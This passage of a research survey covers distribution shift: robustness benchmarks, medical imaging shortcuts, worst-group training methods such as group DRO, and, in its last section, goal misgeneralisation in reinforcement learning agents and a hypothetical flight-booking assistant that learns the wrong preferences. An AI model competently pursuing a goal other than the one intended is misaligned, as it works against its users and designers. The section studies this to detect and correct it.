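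Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers and found that most techniques for improving robustness gave no effective robustness on natural photographs, meaning no accuracy beyond what a classifier's score on the standard test set would predict. Resistance to artificial noise and blur seldom carried over to natural photographs. Only training on larger and more varied data helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were small. Three of the most accurate classifiers trained on extra data scored between 1.1 and 2.1 percentage points above the predicted accuracy.

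### WILDS

Testing a system on new Flickr photographs is a milder change than testing it on data from a new hospital or country. WILDS, a collection of datasets by Koh and colleagues, covers these larger changes. Each dataset records the source of every example, so researchers can train a system on some sources and test it on others. The table shows six of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | Task | What varies | Number of sources |
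|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Find tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 5 |
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a photograph | Camera | 323 |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellite images | Country | 23 |
| Amazon | Predict the rating from a product review | Writer | 2,586 |
| Py150 | Complete computer code | Code repository | 8,421 |
| RxRx1 | Identify a genetic change from cell images | Laboratory batch | 51 |

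Models trained in the ordinary way performed substantially worse on unfamiliar data than on familiar data in all ten datasets. This was expected, because Koh and colleagues had left out datasets without such a gap.

Results on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides from several hospitals, show how unpredictable the gap can be. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and the test slides come from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. Miller and colleagues trained many models on the dataset. Among those with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the spread, so a developer who knew only a model's accuracy at the training hospitals could not have predicted whether it would work at the new one. Strong data augmentation,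 which adds altered copies of the training images, reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

Koh and colleagues also tried training methods designed for distribution shift, but the gaps remained. Some of these methods use labels showing which hospital or camera an image came from to look for patterns that hold across all the training sources. Others try to improve the results for the group that does worst. A method that succeeds in one setting can also fail in another. They cite one that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

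This picture had changed little by October 2025, when *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that no specialised algorithm had shown a significant improvement over ordinary training. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) claims more success. It compares methods that adapt a classifier using a few unlabelled images from the new setting, on three datasets that contain misleading cues, such as the background of a photograph. Some established methods did worse than ordinary training, probably because they make the old and new images statistically alike without distinguishing the object from the background. The paper's own method beat ordinary training by between 6.6% and 49.5%. Those are large gains, but the method was designed to handle such cues, and the three datasets are poor evidence of how it would perform with a new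 hospital or camera.

### When better familiar accuracy goes with worse unfamiliar accuracy

The line slopes upwards in all the cases where Miller and colleagues found a close fit, but it can also slope downwards. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data and many *nuisance features*, which have no bearing on the right answer, can be enough to cause this. A model can fit a wrongly labelled example by relying on an irrelevant detail. This may do little harm on familiar data but a lot where those details vary differently, so the models that fit the training data most closely may do worst on unfamiliar data. Sanyal and colleagues prove for a simple linear classifier that errors on shifted data must be large under certain conditions of this kind.

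Misleading cues can also lower accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation in which a classifier sees a shape and a colour. The shape determines the label, though a classifier that uses only shape is right about 85% of the time in both training and the unfamiliar test. The colour matches the label with probability p in training and 1 − p in the test. As p rose from 0.5 to 0.98, classifiers trained in the ordinary way relied more and more on colour. Their accuracy rose towards 99% in training but fell to 14% on the test.

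*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) reports a less extreme case than a complete reversal of the cue, using pictures of buses and trucks. When the experimenters strengthened the link between colour and type of vehicle from 0.75 to 0.9, accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2%, but the detection score for trucks fell by 21% on test images without the colour bias.

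Unlike Sanyal and colleagues' result, the colour experiments depend on changing the training data. They show that data with a stronger misleading cue can produce a worse system with a better score, but not that the better of two systems trained on the same data will do worse elsewhere. A developer choosing between finished models would need to know whether that happens, and it is unclear how often it does in practice.

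### Large pretrained models

Many recent systems start from a model already trained on a huge, general collection of data. This *pretraining* might make a system more accurate on new photographs than its accuracy on the original test would predict, because the model has seen far more than the data for its specific task.

In 2021, Miller and colleagues took models pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on CIFAR-10 or on WILDS satellite images. Accuracy rose on both familiar and unfamiliar data, but the relationship between the two accuracies stayed the same. On wildlife photographs, the relationship did change. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet shows things from many angles, which helps with photographs from new wildlife cameras but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly overhead.

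ImageNet models applied to CIFAR-10 categories without any CIFAR-10 training also did worse on a rebuilt set of images than on the original, even though they had not been fitted to the original. Their gap was smaller than that of ordinary CIFAR-10 models, so part of the usual drop seems to come from fitting the original collection and part from the new images being harder. Two versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions, scored only slightly above the trend line for ordinary models.

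A pretrained model that does well on unusual pictures may have learned something general, or it may have seen similar pictures before, in which case the test is not really out of distribution for that model. Miller and colleagues' theory allows for this second possibility, since extra training data can contain information about the shift. Taori and colleagues' results suggest that access to more images doesn't fully explain the difference. Of two classifiers that used the same collection of 300 million images, one scored 1.1 points above the line and the other 0.2 below it.

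A direct test would be to remove every training image that resembles the test images, retrain the model and see how much robustness is left. Outsiders can't do this without the training data. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, point out that many developers disclose little or nothing about their training data, so nobody outside the company can say which inputs are new to the model. An input can also resemble the data from one stage of training but not another. A programming request in an odd format may resemble text from pretraining but nothing in the later stage that taught the model to follow instructions.

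Wang and colleagues recommend systems that can look up information, use tools or decline to answer, because no adjustment to a model can supply a fact that is missing from all its data. This argument is sound for missing facts but less useful for a classifier that misreads a photograph.

Pretraining has not removed the trade-offs between kinds of image either. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, Llama-3.2-11B-vision-instruct and Qwen2.5-vl-7b-instruct. As the share of training images with misleading cues rose, both models improved on kinds of misleading cue that were absent from the fine-tuning data, but got worse on ordinary images.

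### Predicting accuracy on unlabelled data

A hospital considering a classifier usually has plenty of its own images but no labels for them. Several methods are designed to predict a model's accuracy from unlabelled images.

One method predicts accuracy on new images from the model's confidence. If a classifier is right on 90% of familiar images, the developer finds the confidence level that 90% of those images exceed. If only 75% of the new images exceed that level, the predicted accuracy is 75%. Another method compares models with one another. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that the rate at which pairs of models agree on unfamiliar data, like accuracy, can be linearly related to the rate on familiar data. Counting agreements requires no labels, so a developer can find that line and use it in place of the accuracy line.

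Yu and colleagues tested ten such methods on 1,444 models and 29 unfamiliar datasets. They scored each method by rank correlation, where 1 means it ranked the models in the right order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. The table shows the scores for the confidence and agreement methods, and how many of the ten methods scored above 0.7, which Yu and colleagues counted as effective.

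| Unfamiliar data | What changes | Confidence | Agreement | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial noise, blur and similar damage | 0.951 | 0.991 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Rebuilt test set | 0.993 | 0.996 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | Rebuilt test set | 0.717 | 0.850 | 4 |
| FMoW | Year and region of satellite images | 0.964 | 0.859 | 4 |
| iWildCam | Camera | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.296 | −0.637 | 2 |
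| CelebA | Only blond men | 0.392 | 0.162 | 0 |
| CheXpert | Only women who are ill | 0.052 | −0.530 | 1 |

Predictions of a classifier's accuracy work well for artificially damaged images, which earlier studies mostly used, but much less well for images from new cameras and hospitals. A high correlation between predicted and actual accuracy can help a hospital pick the best of several models, but even the best one may be too inaccurate to use.

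The three worst results in the benchmark, averaged over all ten methods, each came from testing on a single group that a misleading cue puts at a disadvantage. Two of these groups are blond men in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and ill women in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. In CelebA's training data, most blond people are women. Yu and colleagues explain that ordinary models therefore tend to label blond men as not blond, with high confidence. A method that relies on confidence then counts these wrong labels as probably correct.

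Yu and colleagues tested whether small subsets are hard to predict in general by applying five of the methods to single object categories in another dataset, which had no such cue. The average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79, so the misleading cue seems to cause the failure, rather than the narrowness of the group. A developer with only unlabelled data might therefore get a useful warning about noisy images but none about blond men, unless someone labels enough photographs of them to count the errors.

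## Medical and bird classifiers that relied on the background

Researchers call a misleading cue, such as a person's sex in the CelebA photographs, a *shortcut*. It predicts the right answer in the training data but not everywhere else, and developers may not notice it until the system runs on different data. In medicine, those data may come from another hospital or from patients at an earlier stage of treatment.

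### A pneumonia classifier at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the United States National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one neural network to detect pneumonia using X-rays from NIH, one using X-rays from Mount Sinai and one using both. They then tested each network on new patients from all three sources, although none of these networks had been trained on X-rays from Indiana.

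The table gives the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
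| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai classifiers each did clearly worse at the other hospital. Their smaller drops in Indiana could be due to chance, since only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

The classifier trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test, but within each hospital it did about as well as the classifier trained on that hospital alone. The high pooled score came largely from comparing patients at different hospitals. About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. Mount Sinai therefore supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases in the two collections but only 20% of the other X-rays. Given one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, a program could usually rank them correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues confirmed this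 with a rule that ignored the image and gave every X-ray its hospital's average pneumonia rate, which scored 0.861 on the pooled test.

The difference would matter in a screening programme. When the researchers set the threshold for each test so that the combined classifier caught 95% of pneumonia cases, it correctly cleared 71% of the X-rays without pneumonia in the pooled test, but only 45% at Mount Sinai and 23% at both NIH and Indiana.

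The researchers trained a separate network to test whether an X-ray reveals which hospital it came from. It identified the correct hospital for more than 99.9% of the test images from NIH and Mount Sinai. The corners of the images were especially informative, partly because technicians place a metal token there to mark the patient's left or right side. But the token wasn't necessary, since on average about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence.

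Another network correctly separated Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays in all 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were archived with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they inspected them by hand. Pneumonia was also more common among the inpatients, so even a classifier built for one hospital could use the department as a shortcut.

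These networks show that the information is in the images, but not that the pneumonia classifier used it. A further experiment by Zech and colleagues gives better evidence. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5% in each group. The groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
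|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the classifiers did on new patients from the same two hospitals. They did not improve on patients from Indiana, where their scores were lower, though how much lower is uncertain because there were few cases.

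Shortcuts may not explain all of the differences between hospitals. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray was labelled positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two hospitals. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore come from concept shift. Performance can also vary among external hospital systems, as in a study cited by Zech and colleagues where the AUC of eye-disease classifiers ranged from 0.889 to 0.983.

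### Collapsed lungs with and without chest drains

Testing at another hospital may not expose a shortcut that exists at every hospital. Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray. A classifier can learn to detect the tube, which is often easier to see than the collapse.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier trained on the NIH X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The team then recorded whether each collapsed lung in the test set had one. The classifier's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

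About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients doctors had already treated. A classifier could help untreated patients most, because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

The researchers call this problem *hidden stratification*, meaning that a category contains unrecorded subsets on which a system may perform differently. It can also occur without a shortcut. A hip fracture classifier detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 38 of the 643 fractures.

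An unrecorded subset can also cause a performance gap between recorded groups. Earlier studies had found that classifiers for collapsed lung performed differently on men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that the proportion of patients with drains also differed by sex, and that the performance gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers balanced the data for drains. An auditor who had records of sex but not of drains would have found the gap but not its main cause.

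Specialists can list the important subtypes of a disease in advance and label them in the test set, but they will miss any they don't think of. Reviewing errors exposed the problem with chest drains, though a reviewer may overlook a subset with few cases. Software can also sort images into clusters and compare their error rates. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. The same method did not separate X-rays of limbs into meaningful groups.

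*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out a weakness of clustering methods that group images by a network's internal features. Training encourages a network to discard variation that is irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as small differences in how an X-ray machine takes the image. Those differences can still cause errors, but the features may no longer contain enough information to group the affected images together.

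Newer models that combine vision and language have similar problems. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that models with good average results failed on particular diagnoses. An apparent gap between demographic groups may arise because the groups have different illnesses, so the paper tested every group on the same mix of diagnoses.

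### Birds on the wrong background

With hospital data, researchers can rarely be sure they have found every shortcut. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds in which they controlled the shortcut. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or forest. The classifier must label each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a puffin, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background.

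Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, give the accuracy of an ordinary classifier on each combination.

| Bird and background | Training images | Share of training set | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |

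These figures give an average accuracy of 97.3% when weighted by each group's share of the training set. The classifier gets more than a quarter of the mismatched birds wrong, but they make up only 5% of the images. A classifier that used only the background would score 95%. If all four groups were equally common, the ordinary classifier's average would fall to 85.4%.

### Training for the worst group

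Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it has little reason to improve results for 56 waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues used a different objective, called *group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO:

choose θ so as to minimise the largest, over all groups g, of E[loss(f(x), y) given g].

Unlike the version that Li and colleagues analyse, group DRO protects only against changes in the mix of groups that the developer has named. This avoids preparing for implausible shifts. It also simplifies the problem. The average loss over a mix never exceeds the loss of its worst group, so the worst possible mix consists of that group alone.

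The training method gives each group g a weight q_g, and the weights add up to 1. At each step it takes a training example, notes its group and does two things:

1. It multiplies that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η sets the speed of adjustment, and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
2. It adjusts the network's settings θ to reduce the loss on that example, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight.

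Suppose two groups each start with a weight of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and η is 0.5. After one update for each group, the weights are about 0.40 and 0.60. If the losses stayed the same, the worse group would have 98% of the weight after ten such rounds. In practice, the extra weight usually lowers that group's loss, and the weights shift again. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked only the worst group at every step, was unstable in some settings. Their gradual version takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

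A simpler approach is to give each group a fixed weight inversely proportional to its size. This worked nearly as well on Waterbirds, with a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% compared with 91.4% for group DRO. But it did worse than ordinary training on MultiNLI, a dataset in which a system judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The system can use words such as "never" as a shortcut because they often appear in the contradictions. Weighting by size alone doesn't account for some groups being harder to learn than others.

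#### Why the method needs regularisation

Large neural networks can fit every training example almost perfectly. The training loss is then close to zero for even the worst-performing group, so group DRO has almost nothing left to correct. The network can still fail on new examples from a small group if it has memorised the few in its training data.

*Regularisation* limits how closely a network fits its training data. Sagawa and colleagues tried a strong penalty on large network weights and, separately, stopping training early. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test data.

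| Settings | Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Standard | CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% |

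Regularisation by itself made ordinary training much worse for the rarest group on Waterbirds. A network that cannot fit all its training data has the lowest average loss if its errors fall on rare cases. Group DRO instead minimises the loss on the worst-performing group. Sagawa and colleagues write that it does no better than ordinary training at standard settings. Their results support this for CelebA and MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds Group DRO scored 17 points higher.

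Small groups also tend to lose more accuracy between training and testing. The researchers therefore added C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. With the strong penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%. If C was too large, the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones.

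#### The cost to average accuracy

After tuning both methods, Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7% to 91.4%. For photographs with the same mix as the training set, it lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5%. The average also fell by 2.0 points on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI.

The better choice depends on the images the system will be given. The ordinary classifier that Liu and colleagues tested was right on about 99% of birds on matching backgrounds and 73% of birds on mismatched ones. Judging by these results, group DRO would have the higher average accuracy if more than about a fifth of the birds were on mismatched backgrounds. It also limits the harm from misjudging the mix of images, since a classifier with a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% should be right at least that often on any mix of the four groups.

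### Training with few or no group labels

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. Labelling is expensive, and the developer must already know which groups matter. Nobody had recorded the chest drains in the NIH X-rays until a radiologist noticed the pattern of errors. The labels need not be perfect, however. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment after replacing the label for sex with one for lipstick and adding labels for four irrelevant features, such as glasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% with ordinary training.

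#### Just Train Twice

Liu and colleagues use a classifier's mistakes as a substitute for group labels. Their method first trains an ordinary classifier for a limited time and collects the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a new classifier on the same data, with those examples repeated many times. On the Waterbirds dataset, the first classifier got 87.5% of the waterbirds on land wrong. These birds made up 1.2% of the training set but 19.1% of the mistakes.

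| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Average | 97.3% | 93.3% | 93.5% |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | Average | 95.6% | 88.0% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | Average | 82.4% | 78.6% | 81.4% |
| MultiNLI | Worst group | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | Average | 92.6% | 91.1% | 88.9% |
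| CivilComments | Worst group | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

Classifiers trained to label online comments as toxic or non-toxic on the CivilComments dataset can use mentions of certain religions and races as a shortcut. Across the four datasets, Just Train Twice closed an average of 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO.

The method still needs some group labels. Liu and colleagues chose settings such as the length of the first training run by measuring worst-group accuracy on a separate *validation set* with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, which is lower than with ordinary training.

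A validation set of only 119 labelled birds was enough to reach 86.9% accuracy. But the Waterbirds validation set is unusually helpful because half the birds of each type are on the wrong background. If the 119 birds had the same mix as the training data, only one or two would be waterbirds on land, too few to measure accuracy on that group.

#### Retraining the last layer

A neural network's earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, and its last layer combines these into a decision. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson asked whether ordinary networks fail to learn features of the bird, or learn them but give too much weight to the background.

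An ordinary network trained on Waterbirds did better when tested on birds against a plain grey background, with worst-group accuracy rising from 73.8% to 93.7%. Even a network that had never seen a bird on a mismatched background improved from 38.4% to 94%. The networks had evidently learned to recognise the birds, but the background often overrode that information.

Kirichenko and colleagues therefore keep the features and retrain only the last layer, using a small set of images in which all groups are equally common. This takes minutes even for large networks. The method requires group labels for the small set, and it can't help if the earlier layers never learned the right feature. In one experiment, the researchers joined a handwritten digit, which served as the shortcut, to a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit matched the right answer in every training image, they could not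 recover the harder feature, the vehicle, with high accuracy.

#### Inferring the groups

Some developers label a small sample by group and train a model to predict the groups of the remaining examples. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes one such method, Spread Spurious Attribute, which then applies group DRO to the predicted groups. The paper also mentions a simpler alternative that ignores groups and balances the classes, for example by training on as many waterbirds as landbirds.

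Liu and colleagues note that balancing classes roughly matched group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments. Class balancing may also explain part of their own method's success, because the first classifier's mistakes included many waterbirds on water, whose background was not misleading but whose class was rare. When Liu and colleagues removed these birds from the set of mistakes, worst-group accuracy fell by 6 points.

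### Which gains hold up

In *Change is Hard* (2023), Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested 20 training methods on 12 datasets, training more than 10,000 models. They distinguished four problems that can leave a group with poor results: a feature may act as a shortcut to the answer, a type of person or background may be rare, such a type may be missing from the training data, or an answer may be rare. Existing methods improved results for the worst-performing group with some of these problems but not others. A method that works on a dataset with a strong shortcut may therefore do little for patients who are uncommon in the training data.

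They also found that developers can partly solve the validation problem by choosing settings based on accuracy on the worst *class*, such as waterbirds or ill patients. This worked surprisingly well using only the ordinary labels, without any group information.

*Rank2Replace* (Feng, Liao and Lin, 2026) supports using group labels when the shortcut is known. It compared fourteen existing methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and two other image datasets. All the methods used the same fixed image features, so the scores are not comparable with those of Sagawa and colleagues. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over the datasets, was 47.8% for ordinary training and 62.5% for last-layer retraining with correct group labels. The best result with labels from a vision-language model was 61.3%. Adding random errors to the labels at a rate of 50% lowered the accuracy of the five methods that used them by 4 to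 19 points.

Yu and colleagues concluded from older comparisons that no algorithm has significantly improved on ordinary training. Their conclusion seems too broad for cases where developers know the relevant groups.

Feng and colleagues propose a method that needs no group labels. A vision-language model ranks the regions of each image by relevance to the task. During training, the method keeps the top-ranked region and replaces the rest with regions from another image. It averaged 65.3%, the highest of any single method, but reached only 60.9% on CelebA, compared with 84.1% for last-layer retraining. This may be because swapping regions removes a background more easily than it removes the signs of sex from a face. The researchers chose settings by a general measure of accuracy rather than by worst-group accuracy, which may have lowered the scores of some rival methods.

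The success of last-layer retraining on images of birds and celebrities may not carry over to medical data. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve accuracy for the worst-performing group but remains susceptible to shortcuts.

Raising a classifier's worst-group accuracy can also make its alarms less reliable, which worst-group accuracy does not measure. Yang and colleagues found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision, the share of a classifier's alarms that are correct in the worst case. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients without chest drains have a collapsed lung, and a classifier catches 12 of them and raises 28 false alarms. Its developers then make it more sensitive, and it catches 18 but raises 162 false alarms.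 If ill and healthy patients count as separate groups, worst-group accuracy rises from 60% to 83%, but precision falls from 30% to 10%. Doctors would have to check 180 patients instead of 40 to find six more collapsed lungs.

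## Trained agents that pursue the wrong goal in new situations

A system that acts over many steps can rely on a shortcut, just as a classifier can, but instead of giving one wrong label it may skilfully carry out a long series of actions that its designers did not want. Much of the research on this problem uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. The standard demonstration is a simple video game.

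### The CoinRun experiment

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

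An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment on 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.1% of them. A crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.5%, and the trained agent's small lead may reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues scored their runs differently, separating agents that ran past the coin from those that died or got stuck, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

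Shah, Varma and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022) tested the same behaviour by making the coin invisible. The agent's average reward hardly changed, which suggests it had been hitting coins by chance.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent ran past it far less often, and more randomisation reduced this further. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins in the rightmost fifth of the level could also collect coins placed elsewhere.

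The 2% result is striking because, at the miss rate that Armstrong and colleagues measured, an agent that ignored the coin would lose the reward in only about 0.8% of the training levels. Rare training examples don't always have this much effect. In the Waterbirds training set, 5% of the birds were mismatched with their backgrounds, but the ordinary classifier still relied on the background. One possible reason is that a network can memorise 240 unusual photographs more easily than thousands of varied levels.

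In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent was a mouse that had to find cheese, which was always in the top right corner of a maze. The researchers then varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

### Two goals that earn the same reward

In the original CoinRun training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. If the designers had rewarded the agent for reaching the end instead of the coin, every action would have earned the same reward, so training would have produced the same agent. More levels of the same kind could not have separated the two goals, for the same reason as in Zhao's proof. Which behaviour the agent learns depends on chance and on which is easier to learn with its network and training method, and "go right" may be easier than "find the coin".

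Shah and colleagues illustrate the problem with an assistant that learns to book flights from the past choices of a customer, Alice. She dislikes high prices, night flights and especially stops. Her preferences correspond to the score

−1 × cost − 5 × stops − 3 if the flight is at night.

The assistant looks for a scoring rule that explains her choices and happens to find

+1 × cost − 5 × stops + 2 if the flight is at night.

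The table shows the two choices it learned from.

| Choice | Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cost 7, non-stop, night (chosen) | −10 | 9 |
| 1 | Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| 1 | Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| 2 | Cost 8, non-stop, night (chosen) | −11 | 10 |
| 2 | Cost 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| 2 | Cost 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |

Both rules put Alice's flight first each time. If the options are instead a non-stop day flight costing 4 and a non-stop night flight costing 9, Alice's scores are −4 and −12 but the assistant's are 4 and 11, so it books the more expensive night flight. Both training choices were between a non-stop flight and flights with a stop, and the penalty for stops was large enough to hide the assistant's errors about price and time of day.

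An agent can also keep a wrong goal when its training data contain evidence against it. In a game called Keys and Chests, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game heading for the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it had.

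If the problem is missing information, a small amount from a person may be enough to fix it. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 of the changed CoinRun levels without any reward. Their algorithm then proposed two possible goals, roughly "reach the end" and "get the coin", and a person could pick the right one by comparing two pictures. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of test levels, compared with 65.4% for an agent that pursued the average of both goals without a human choice. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result harder for others to check.

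### Wrong goals and lost skills

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by three conditions. In the new situation, the system is still capable of the intended task, its behaviour does not fit that task, and its behaviour fits some other task that it performs well. They count a system as capable if a little more training or a change of instructions would get it to do the task, though they call this part of the definition provisional.

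In one example, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know at the start. During training, a second character often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced this guide with one that took a wrong order. The agent followed the new guide and lost points at the wrong spheres, even though its inputs included the rewards it had just received. The agent did far worse than a program that moved at random.

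When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This loss of skill lowered its score less than following the wrong guide did, because an agent that does nothing useful usually scores about zero. The agent with the wrong guide could still navigate around obstacles, so it kept arriving at the wrong places.

A low score alone doesn't show which failure has occurred, so *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also measures how well agents do at the suspected wrong goal, without using that measure in training. In its version of Keys and Chests, no test level has more than three reachable chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys is probably collecting them for no purpose.

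Langosco and colleagues propose a more general test, which estimates how likely it is that an agent's path came from pursuing a goal rather than from fixed reactions to whatever was in front of it. They tried it on artificial paths across a grid, built to be clear examples. The calculated probability that the agent had a goal was above 99.9% for paths that led efficiently to the wrong square and about 7% for mostly random wandering. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

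### Is "goal" the right word?

Shah and colleagues' definition concerns only behaviour, so a network can meet it without representing a goal or having anything like a desire. This makes the definition easy to apply, but several goals may fit the same behaviour.

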